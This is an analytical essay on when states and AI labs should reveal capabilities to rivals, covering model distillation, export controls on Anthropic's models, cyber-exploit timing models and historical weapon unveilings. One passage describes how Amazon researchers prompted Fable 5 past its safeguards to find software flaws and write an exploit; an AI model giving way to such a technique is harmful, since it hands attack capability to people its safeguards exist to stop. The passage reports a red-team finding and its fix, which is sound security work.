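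The Decoder argues that the cyber tests support the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn plenty of general knowledge and programming but little about exploits. Kimi K3's results fit this pattern. It ranks very high overall, but on a benchmark of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser it scored 32%, while the leading American models, which the institutes tested with their filters off, scored 76%. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws.

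This is suggestive, but it has two problems. CAISI's figures show Chinese models trailing in cyber capability since early 2025, long before Fable existed, so the weakness needs no new explanation. Moonshot also had little time to use Fable 5, which was on sale from June 9 to June 12 and again from July 1, while Kimi K3 came out on July 16. Unless Moonshot had some other way to access it, that left about 18 days, which is enough for some late training but not for building a model.

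Distillation probably saves a follower some months on abilities that the leader sells openly, and much less on abilities that the leader's filters block. The accused labs used hundreds of thousands or millions of exchanges, so a demonstration in which foreign experts ask 200 questions gives their country very little to train on. The state giving the demonstration can cap the number of questions, and it should be strictest about answers in the field it wants to protect.

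The American government is now trying to penalize distillation without banning it. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration defends legitimate distillation and open models but accuses Moonshot of theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering a trade blacklisting and sanctions, but an official quoted in Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* called the blacklist discussions preliminary.

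### Prompts and techniques

The right instructions, tools and number of attempts can bring out abilities in a model that a casual user would never see, and other instructions can get it past its safeguards. Anyone who watches a demonstration closely may learn some of these techniques, and a published transcript reveals them in full. A technique may be only a few lines of text, so a rival can try it the same day.

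A rival can use a technique on the sender's model, if it has access, or on its own model. The second use is easy to overlook, because the rival's model may already have the ability and the rival may not know how to draw it out.

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and to write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic's first statement said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The demonstration therefore revealed nothing that a Chinese lab could not already do.

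Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes judging how serious such a bypass is by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much skill and effort an attack still requires, and how easily someone can find the technique. These criteria suit a leak audit well.

The owner of a closed model can repair this kind of leak afterward. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. But the owner can't prevent the technique's use on a rival's own models.

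### The June 2026 export control

The Amazon finding led the Commerce Department to issue an order by letter on June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The letter required a licence for any foreign user of either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked all users.

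According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The order also treated remote use of the model as an export, although the industry had relied on three advisory opinions the department issued between 2009 and 2014 for the view that such use was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

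Anthropic and the government disagreed about what had gone wrong. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that recalling models on that standard would halt nearly all new releases. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

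On June 26 the department let a group of trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned at first only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic has offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and staff to help test them, in return for what *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls a fragile truce. No similar order against a named model appears to have followed, but lifting this one left open whether the department may control remote access this way.

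The episode shows that a government can stop access within hours if it accepts that its own citizens and allies will lose access too, but it can't retrieve what users have already collected, in this case over the three days before the order. A rival may also take an abrupt ban as a sign that the government thinks the model is dangerous, which is stronger evidence of the model's capabilities than a company's launch page. Axios reports that American labs may now be wary of showing their most capable models, so a government that uses this power often may have fewer company demonstrations to build on.

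### Test problems

A sender needs difficult problems to prove that a model can do something difficult, and a rival can train on those problems. Problems whose answers a computer can check are especially useful for reinforcement learning, and labs value them enough that they have had Claude produce them in bulk.

Test problems leak when a sender publishes a benchmark, gives sample tasks to an inspector, or runs its tests on a computer the rival controls. A lab with a training system in place could probably use them for training within days. A few dozen problems won't teach a model a general skill, but a large set with automatic checking might. The sender also can no longer use the test to measure the rival's ability, since a rival that has trained on it will score well whether or not it has the underlying skill. Training on public tests may be one reason public benchmarks understate the gap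 between open and closed models, although private testers sometimes run open models through outside hosting companies, which may lower the models' scores.

The remedy is to withhold some problems and retire those already shown. CAISI used two unpublished test sets when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. A sender can also let the rival bring its own problems, in which case any problems leaked would be the rival's.

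### The weights

A rival that obtains the weights can run as many queries as it likes without anyone watching, remove the safeguards, train the model further and use it to train other models. The weights do not contain the training data or a description of the training method, so the rival may still struggle to build the next version.

A demonstration on the sender's own servers does not hand over the weights. The risk of theft rises when the sender moves the model to a neutral site or gives copies to more partners, because each copy is another target. Open release gives the weights to everyone, including the rival. UK AISI describes the growing cyber capabilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Once a model has been downloaded, no later order can do for it what the June order did for Fable 5.

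Hardware is the main thing that slows a rival down. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip can hold. A government or large company can overcome this quickly, so it would probably delay a serious rival by days or weeks.

### Scoring five kinds of reveal

The table scores each kind of reveal on every item in the audit, from 0 (the rival gets nothing) to 3 (it gets all it could want). The scores are rough judgements for a capability that the rival did not already expect, and planners should replace them with estimates for their own case. Adding the scores up would be misleading, because a 3 for weights can do more damage than everything else in the row.

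A press statement scores only 1 for possibility because a sceptical rival will discount it. The same statement from a lab with a record of accurate claims would be more convincing and leak more. The scores for the supervised session apply if the rival's experts bring their own problems, the sender limits them to a few hundred questions, and the model stays on the sender's servers. Such a session proves the capability about as well as public access does, but gives away far fewer outputs.

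| Kind of reveal | Possibility | Method | Outputs | Techniques | Test problems | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement without figures | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Technical report with scores and examples | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Supervised session for the rival's experts | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Public access through a paid service | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Open weights | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

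## Capabilities that are lost when they are shown

The leak audit set aside exploits that stop working once a rival has seen them. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to break into a system or damage it. The most valuable exploits rely on a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. Demonstrating an exploit can reveal the flaw and prompt a patch, and so can using it in an attack. But saving the exploit is risky too, because someone else may find the flaw first.

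### When to use up a secret

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats cracked codes, double agents and new weapons as the same kind of resource, because each can surprise an enemy but using it risks exposing it. One popular history claims that Britain let German bombers hit Coventry in 1940 to hide that it was reading German codes. Other historians dispute this, but Britain did have to weigh the benefit of acting on decoded messages against the risk of revealing that it could read them.

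In Axelrod's model, leaders know the current stakes but can only guess future ones. Their best policy is to set a threshold and use the resource the first time the stakes reach it. He illustrates this with a die, where the number rolled represents the stakes. On average, a player who uses the resource on the first roll earns $7, one who waits for a three or more earns $8.25, and one who waits for a six loses $3.

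A game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the resource pays three times the number rolled, in dollars, gives exactly these averages. Waiting for a three or higher takes 1.5 rolls on average, which cost $5.25, and pays an average of $13.50. Waiting for a six takes six rolls on average, which cost $21, and pays $18.

Axelrod warns the other side that its leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes are high, which is when a patient opponent uses the secret it has been saving. He also credits William Harris with the point that important occasions are rare in a long peace, so a secret may expire before one arrives. The owner then has a reason to reveal it deliberately before then, to influence the rival's defence spending and deployments.

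### Stealth and persistence

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapt the model to exploits, which sometimes survive being used. It has four main quantities:

- Stealth, S, is the probability that the exploit will still work next year if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work next year if the owner does not use it.
- The stakes, s, are what the owner would gain by using it today. The owner knows today's stakes and how likely each level is in future.
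- The discount rate, w, is what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today, typically about 0.9.

Suppose the owner uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach a threshold T, and gains G(T) on average when it does. The exploit's value, V, is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

The first part covers years when the owner uses the exploit and the second covers years when it waits. Solving for V gives

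V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Take stakes that are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, with w = 0.9 and P = 0.8. If stealth is 0.1 and the threshold is 3, the owner uses the exploit in four years out of six and gains 4.5 on average. The top of the fraction is 3, the bottom is 0.28 + 0.42 = 0.70, and the exploit is worth 4.29. Axelrod and Iliev calculate the value for each threshold:

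| Use the exploit when the stakes reach | Value if S = 0.1 | Value if S = 0.5 | Value if S = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 6.36 | **12.50** |
| 2 | 4.14 | **6.60** | 11.90 |
| 3 | **4.29** | 6.52 | 10.71 |
| 4 | 4.20 | 6.02 | 8.93 |
| 5 | 3.74 | 4.95 | 6.55 |
| 6 | 2.60 | 3.08 | 3.57 |

Using the exploit lowers its chance of surviving from P to S, its stealth, which reduces its expected future value to the owner by w(P − S)V. If S is 0.1, the loss is 0.9 × 0.7 × 4.29, or about 2.7, so the owner should wait if the stakes are 2 and use the exploit if they are 3. If S is 0.8, using the exploit doesn't make it any less likely to survive, so the owner should use it at every opportunity.

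A public demonstration has a stealth of about zero, since it tells the victim what to fix. The future value the owner loses by showing an exploit depends heavily on how long the secret would otherwise have lasted. If persistence is 0.8, the owner loses 2.8. If persistence is only 0.3, the owner loses less than 1 and should show the exploit for even the smallest gain in the example.

The highest stakes in these figures are only a few times the lowest, but a war matters far more than an ordinary dispute. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an owner with stealth of 0.1 should wait until the stakes are 16 or 32. A state that is saving an exploit for a war should therefore rarely give it up to demonstrate a capability in peacetime.

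Axelrod and Iliev use Stuxnet as an example of good timing. This computer worm temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It had low persistence because it relied on four zero-days, any of which someone else might have found. It also hid its effects well and escaped detection for 17 months. Both features favoured early use.

Axelrod and Iliev's example of bad timing is China's halt to rare-earth exports in September 2010, during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained. China controlled 97% of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used up a long-lasting advantage on a minor dispute, but they overestimated the loss. New mines and refineries take much longer to build than a software patch,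 and China still dominated the trade in 2025, when it restricted exports again to considerable effect.

A critic on a University of Kent blog objected that users of the model must guess probabilities and assign numbers to things no one can measure. This is a fair objection to using the model to pick a date for an attack. It is less damaging when the model is used for comparing exploits, because a planner may know that one flaw will probably outlast another without knowing either probability.

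### Why cyber threats are hard to prove

In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue that cyber weapons are much better for winning a conflict than for deterring one. They contrast them with nuclear missiles, which the Soviet Union could parade through Red Square because knowing about them did little to help the United States stop them. With a cyber threat, as with the ten sample flaws, the details that convince the target also help it protect itself, but a threat without details sounds like a bluff. They call this the cyber commitment problem, because the target can't credibly promise not to use the proof to protect itself.

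The main worry is attacks on the systems that leaders use to control nuclear weapons. Suppose one state, A, has secretly disabled its rival B's ability to launch. A can't reveal this without losing the advantage, and B goes on making threats that it can no longer carry out. Each side thinks it is in the stronger position, so neither has much reason to back down.

One objection to the idea that cyber threats can't deter is that a state can have a reputation for skill without showing its next weapon. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that the United States probably gained some deterrence from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Edward Snowden's leaks about its surveillance. But they point out that the United States intended neither, and that the leaks ruined methods the National Security Agency had spent years developing. A state can still benefit from attacks that have already come to light, since their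 secrecy is already lost. But the resulting reputation is better evidence of the state's general skill than of what it can do to a particular target now.

Some access is also hard to remove. Gartzke and Lindsay give the example of wireless implants in hardware that the victim can't easily reach. An attacker with several independent ways in could show one and keep the others, although the demonstration might prompt a search that finds them all. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center similarly recommends deliberately revealing one perishable cyber tactic to make a wider threat believable. But this works only if the target believes the attacker has more. Axelrod and Iliev cite reports that the best zero-days sold for over $100,000, so even a weak state could buy one and demonstrate it.

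Finally, victims may patch slowly. One study that Axelrod and Iliev cite found that about 30% of disclosed flaws were still unpatched after a month. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an attacker could do with AI before victims patch. The researchers gave Anthropic's models 18 security patches for the Firefox browser and asked them to work backwards to the flaws. Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits, the first in under an hour. Mozilla had published the patch for that first flaw in its source code 18 days before it released the repaired browser. From 21 Windows patches, the model built eight more exploits at an average cost of about $2,000. A fast Windows updating service takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a fleet's machines, and forces a restart only on day 11.

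A revealed flaw may therefore stay usable for days, and for much longer in industrial controllers that operators can update only during fixed maintenance periods. But the patch also helps others attack systems that haven't installed it, including criminals who might use the flaw against hospitals in the state that revealed it. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Google had discovered an AI framework built to turn patches into exploits. Slow patching weakens the claim that revealing a flaw immediately removes the threat, but it also makes revealing the flaw more dangerous to third parties.

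### What war-game players did with a perishable weapon

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran war games with 580 players in 115 teams to see how cyber weapons would affect a nuclear crisis. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Schneider and colleagues assigned the teams at random to four groups:

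- Some had an exploit that could cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons.
- Some learned from their intelligence services that the neighbour had such an exploit against them.
- Some were in both positions.
- A control group was in neither.

According to the briefing, the exploit had a high chance of success, but it was unclear how long the access or its effects would last. Teams first planned a response to an uprising that the neighbour had stirred up in the disputed region. They then faced an invasion while the neighbour was considering a nuclear first strike.

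No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of the teams with only an exploit used them, compared with 11% of the teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability and none of the teams without an exploit. Only nine teams used them, so the gap between 21% and 11% could easily be chance. The results for the exploit itself are clearer. In the second scenario, 82% of the exploit-only teams and 92% of the teams with both used it. Over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

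In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of the plans included the cyber exploit. Nearly half of those 39 combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. Schneider and colleagues attribute the use of the exploit to overconfidence, because players trusted the exploit more than the vulnerability even though the briefings described both in equally uncertain terms. Many players also thought a covert attack was less likely to escalate the crisis.

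The teams with only a vulnerability were roughly in the position of a state that believes a rival's claim to have an exploit. About 60% of their players in the first scenario, and 48% in the second, said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that a cyber threat can deter a target that believes it. But some vulnerable teams gave junior commanders the authority to launch, or automated the launch decision. These measures might have defeated the exploit, but they would have made an accidental nuclear war more likely. A state that reveals access to a rival's nuclear controls might provoke the same reaction.

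The games had no live opponent, and Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. The games are therefore better evidence of how people are tempted to use such a weapon than of how often a crisis would end in nuclear war.

### One exploit and a model that finds more

A state loses less by showing an attack if it has an AI model that can find flaws to replace it. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the components of an attack and combine those into a complete one. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* notes that the model turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship managed two. Losing one of the 181 to a patch would hardly matter to an attacker. Green and Long find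 that states signal more readily when they can replace a capability, which suggests that owners of such models will be less secretive than owners of single exploits.

A state's supply of usable flaws lasts only while its rival is slower at finding and fixing them. Suppose the state's model finds 40 usable flaws a month in the rival's systems. If the rival fixes 5% of the state's stock each month, the stock levels off at 800. If the rival has a similar model and fixes half of the stock each month, it levels off at 80. Ten flaws take about a week to find in both cases, but showing them uses up an eighth of the smaller stock. The smaller stock is also less threatening to the rival. And the model would probably find fewer than 40 flaws a month, because the rival would find many of them first.

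Axelrod and Iliev could assume high persistence because different people rarely found the same flaw. Over three years, researchers independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5% of the hundreds of flaws found in Chrome and Firefox. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. But Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model, and any intelligence service that was saving one of those flaws lost it.

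Axelrod and Iliev predicted that more searching for software flaws would make unused exploits less likely to keep working, which would lead their owners to use them sooner. A company that announces a model to help defenders find flaws may therefore give every state with a stockpile of exploits a reason to use them before they stop working.

Defenders are finding flaws faster than they can fix them. By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Most of the usual 90-day repair period remained, but some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. (Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws, to which VulnCheck counted only two bulk updates in five months.) *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more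 than double the total for 2025. It also describes outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations that may have come from rushed patching.

How quickly a rival catches up depends partly on how unusual the model is. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. The security company Aisle had already reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. Mythos does seem better at building exploits. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview built eight, while Claude Opus 4.8, the next best Anthropic model tested, built two. A defender doesn't need to build exploits, so a rival could use a weaker model to remove many of the flaws that a stronger one could exploit.

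The rival could also remove many flaws at once without finding each one. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting important components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, and adding protections that block whole classes of exploit. The rival would know where to start if a demonstration revealed which kinds of flaw a model is good at finding.

### Which AI capabilities survive being shown

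The table sorts some AI capabilities by how well they would still work after a rival had seen them. The classifications are judgements, and a capability could belong in a lower class if the rival reacts quickly.

| Capability | After display | What the rival can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough computing power to run millions of AI agents | Survives | Build its own, which takes years |
| AI that speeds up a state's own weapons research | Survives | Try to copy it |
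| A model that finds and exploits software flaws | Decays | Run a similar model on its own software and rebuild weak components |
| AI that detects submarines in sensor data | Decays | Change routes and make its submarines quieter |
| One exploit for an unknown flaw | Vanishes | Install a patch |
| A pattern that makes a rival's drones misidentify a vehicle | Vanishes | Retrain the drones' software |

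Even if a capability still works after it is shown, showing it can shrink its owner's lead, because the rival may copy it. The leak audit measures that loss in months.

Whether a capability belongs in this class also depends on the target. An exploit for an office computer may keep working for a few days after a demonstration, while one for a power station's controllers may keep working until the next maintenance shutdown. The state that demonstrated the power station exploit might have time to use it as a threat, but only in that crisis.

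If a state has to reveal some flaws as proof, it should choose those it would soon lose anyway. It can roughly identify these by running the best open-weight model on the same software, since the rival can do that too. The state loses little by revealing the flaws this model finds, but they are weak proof because the rival could have found them itself. It would do better to reveal flaws that the model misses in software the rival is about to replace.

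## What the unveiling of secret weapons teaches

Governments have often had to decide whether to unveil a secret weapon, and historians now know how rivals responded to some of the older decisions. Green and Long tested their rule on the long contest between Soviet submarines and the American forces that hunted them.

### Green and Long's rule

Green and Long argue that the decision to reveal a capability depends on its uniqueness and the adversary's responsiveness, and that revealing it is more beneficial when both are low. If the rival fixes the weakness that a capability exploits, a state with ten such capabilities still has nine, while a state with one has none. If the fix would take ten years, the state keeps most of the military benefit for most of that time, even if the rival understands the problem perfectly.

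*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) contrasts a capability the United States kept secret with one it revealed. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING, which could interfere with how the Soviets commanded their forces, including nuclear ones. Washington said nothing about it because the programme was hard to replace and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, Washington released intercepted Soviet air-defence radio calls to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. Listening to such calls was useful but hardly unique. To stop it, the Soviets would have needed expensive new procedures and encryption, which their air-defence forces were likely to resist.

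Secrecy did not protect CANOPY WING for long. East German intelligence found out about it, and the Soviets may have repaired their nuclear command systems in the mid-1980s.

The rule is unclear when a capability is unique but hard to counter, or replaceable but easy to counter. It also applies mainly to long peacetime competition, as Long explains in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast episode. In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, a reveal may make the rival back down. But unless the revealing state has secured a lasting concession, the rival can then fix its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later. Revealing a capability in a crisis looks more promising in the CSIS crisis model.

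### The submarine evidence

In the 1960s the United States could track the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to come fairly close to the American coast. Washington valued the tracking because it had few other ways to get warning of a major war, and it expected the Soviets to find a way to counter the tracking if they learned of it. For both reasons, the navy kept the capability very secret.

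John Walker, an American sailor who spied for Moscow, and his accomplices revealed that the United States could track Soviet submarines. The Soviet Union built missiles with much longer ranges and moved its submarines to waters near home, where its own forces could protect them. The United States needed years to recover part of the tracking ability it had lost.

By the 1980s American officials believed that the Soviets would have great trouble building quiet submarines, however much they knew. Chiefs of naval operations began to speak openly about hunting Soviet submarines, including in testimony to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American industrial strength that was too high to climb. Long thinks this was fairly effective.

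The evidence from the 1960s is stronger, because the Soviets changed their submarine programme after they learned the secret. But Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points to a second motive for the change. The Soviet navy had long preferred to fight defensively, and longer-range missiles let it do so. The effect of the openness of the 1980s is harder to judge. American confidence was also partly misplaced, since Soviet submarines became much quieter during that decade, helped by what Walker had told Moscow. A state can only estimate a rival's responsiveness, and if it gets the estimate wrong, it may reveal a capability that the rival is about to defeat.

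### The objection about the spread of technology

Green and Long's two variables measure how much a state would lose if its rival defended itself, but not what happens if the rival copies the capability. David Allison and Stephen Herzog took up this risk in an exchange with Green and Long, published as *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020). Copying gives the rival a weapon of its own, while a countermeasure only takes away the state's advantage. Third countries that were not the intended audience may also copy the capability.

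The objection is most serious for the capabilities that the rule treats as safest to reveal. If a state has several ways of attacking a target and its rival can't defend against any of them, the rule favours revealing one. But if the rival can copy it, the state may soon face an attack that it can't defend against either.

Green and Long's case suggests that revealing a capability does not always let a rival copy it. The rival still has to build the technology and learn to use it, and it can fail at either step. The Soviets knew that quiet submarines were valuable long before they could make them. This argument is convincing when copying a capability takes specialised factories and years of practice.

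### Mahnken's selective disclosure

Thomas Mahnken heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defence think tank. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, is less concerned with avoiding a response than with choosing which response to provoke. He describes three ways to develop a weapon:

- In a standard programme, the government announces the weapon when work begins, and the rival learns more as the work goes on.
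- In a classified programme, the government hides the weapon or its main features to delay the rival's response.
- In selective disclosure, the government shows something on purpose so that the rival will react, ideally at great expense.

He also separates the date when a government unveils a weapon from the date when the rival learns in detail what it can do, which may be years later. Rivals usually need to see a weapon in combat, or get hold of one, before they can build a good countermeasure.

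Some demonstrations announce a new capability and a willingness to use it. Others lead the rival into a technological dead end, or get some last value from a capability that is becoming obsolete. Mahnken's example of a dead end is the Soviet MiG-25 interceptor and SA-5 missile, two very expensive weapons built to counter high, fast American aircraft. Most of those aircraft never entered service, and American bombers ended up flying low instead. The example shows that a rival can waste money on the wrong threat. But the United States did not plan this, so it is little evidence of whether a government can make that happen deliberately.

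Mahnken would have a planner ask five things before a reveal:

1. How much does the rival care about this capability?
2. How will its bureaucracy react?
3. How quickly could it respond?
4. How much would the response cost?
5. How soon could the revealing state take the next step?

The questions about speed and the next step largely restate Green and Long's variables. The question about cost adds to them, because the revealing state benefits if its rival's response is slow and expensive. The Soviet Union spent about 15% of its military budget on air defence, so American strategists had good reason to think a new bomber would make it spend more.

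Mahnken doubts that the United States could repeat this against China. The Soviet economy was a fraction of the size of the American one, so Washington could afford contests in which it outspent Moscow. Against China, each dollar the United States spends would have to cost Beijing more than a dollar, perhaps much more.

### The F-117 and the B-2

Lockheed designed the F-117 attack aircraft and Northrop designed the B-2 bomber to be very hard to detect on radar. The government revealed this stealth technology in stages. In August 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced a technology that he said "alters the military balance significantly". The Pentagon unveiled the F-117 on November 10, 1988, five years after it became operational, and put the B-2 on display 12 days later.

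Brown did not say how close the first aircraft was to service. In 1988 the Pentagon released one blurred photograph of the F-117 and let guests at the B-2 ceremony see the bomber only from the front. A journalist from *Aviation Week* photographed the rest from a small plane. The Pentagon still classified details of the materials and how well each aircraft avoided particular radars.

Soviet officials had known about the stealth research since 1975, when *Aviation Week* reported it within a year of the first concept studies. In 1988 the CIA judged that they knew enough to anticipate the threat, but had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter it. They may also have been misled. An organiser of an American deception campaign claimed that the Pentagon planted misleading details about stealth after French intelligence obtained records of what the KGB was trying to steal. Green and Long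 describe the campaign as letting the Soviets know that stealth worked while misleading them about how.

Most of the design stayed secret for many years, but some of it leaked. The FBI discovered that one engineer had sold information about the B-2's radar, and charged another with trying to sell other B-2 secrets. A serious compromise came in 1999, when Serbian forces shot down an F-117 and reportedly gave pieces of it to Russia. The basic theory had never been secret. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published it in 1962, and Lockheed's engineers worked from an American translation.

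After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet military increased its air-defence budget by 8% a year. In 1986 the Los Angeles Times carried a report, *Soviet ‘Stealth’ Plane Believed Spotted*, that American satellites had photographed a possible Soviet stealth prototype, but the Soviet Union never put a stealth fighter into service. Mahnken's shorter article (2021), also called *Selective Disclosure*, presents the two unveilings as part of a decades-long effort to impose costs on Moscow.

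The dates fit this account poorly. The F-117 entered service in 1983, so the spending increase began well before the 1988 unveilings. Brown's announcement may have contributed, but he made it during an election campaign, partly to answer criticism of President Carter for cancelling the B-1 bomber. The F-117 would also soon need a budget too large to hide. The Reagan administration then waited until just after the 1988 election to show the aircraft. Domestic politics seems to explain the timing at least as well as strategy does.

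The United States had unusually good grounds for thinking a reveal was safe. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. In 1985, American intelligence agencies estimated that stealth aircraft could penetrate Soviet air defences for at least another decade. They based this estimate on the limits of Soviet sensors, the size of the air-defence system and how long Soviet weapons took to develop.

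### The Homing Overlay Experiment

The US Army's Homing Overlay Experiment tested whether an interceptor could destroy a ballistic missile warhead by crashing into it. The Army ran four tests between February 1983 and June 1984. The first three failed, and officials announced that the fourth had succeeded.

They did not mention a plan to deceive the Soviet Union, in which the Army would blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that the test looked like a hit. In August 1993, *The New York Times* reported claims that scientists had rigged the successful test, fooling Congress as well as Moscow. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* summarised the claims, including one that Caspar Weinberger, defense secretary at the time of the test, had approved the deception. Weinberger would neither confirm nor deny it.

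Congress asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to investigate. They examined whether the interceptor and target had collided and whether the interceptor had a hidden guidance system. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that a deception plan had existed for the first two tests, but found that it had not affected their results. It found no evidence that the Pentagon had deceived Congress about the fourth test. According to Mahnken, the Army was ready to fake a hit in any of the first three tests. Before the fourth, he says, it removed the explosives but made the target easier for the interceptor's infrared sensors to find. Most likely, the hit was real but the target was easier than a real warhead would have been.

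Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously more than a year before the successful test. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalled that when President Reagan announced a missile-defence programme, they saw it as another success for American technology. The test may have made them more worried, but his account of their earlier reaction is not evidence that it did.

Soviet engineers could learn little about how to build an interceptor from news of a hit, and the press did not report the deception plan for about nine years. The Soviet response was largely diplomatic. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev made limits on the American programme a condition for deep cuts in nuclear weapons.

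The Pentagon had abandoned the deception long before it became public. After two misses, officials could hardly present the system as reliable. They also feared that if Soviet leaders discovered the bluff, those leaders would doubt American technology more generally. Officials could not easily mislead Soviet observers without also misleading the members of Congress who funded the programme.

### The Smyth Report

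On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a technical history of the atomic bomb programme by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, wanted it to give the public some information and to set a clear limit on what the programme's scientists could discuss.

Smyth described the physics, how the work was organised and the main ways of producing uranium and plutonium for a bomb. He left out how the plutonium bomb worked, along with most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering.

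A Soviet reader of the Smyth Report could infer which production methods had worked, and so which were worth funding. That was more useful than knowing that a bomb was possible, which everyone knew after Hiroshima. The Soviets published a Russian translation within months. The first American edition briefly mentioned that fission by-products could "poison" a reactor and shut it down, but a later edition omitted this. The Soviet translators noticed the omission and inferred that the point mattered.

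The bomb's design did leak, but through spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a near copy.

Stalin set up a committee to run a crash programme to build the atomic bomb on August 20, 1945, eight days after Smyth's history of the American project came out. The bombing of Hiroshima explains that decision much better than the book does. The book may have saved Soviet engineers some time afterwards, but historians can't easily separate its contribution from that of the spy Klaus Fuchs. Unlike stolen documents, it could be given to engineers who were not allowed to know about the spies.

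### The J-20's first flight

China's J-20 stealth fighter made its first publicised flight in Chengdu on January 11, 2011, while US defense secretary Robert Gates was in Beijing. Photographs of the aircraft on a runway had been circulating on Chinese websites for about two weeks, and the censors had left them up. Mahnken puts "accidental" in quotation marks when he describes this reveal.

The photographs showed the aircraft's shape and size. China withheld details of its engines, radar and coatings, and did not say when production would begin.

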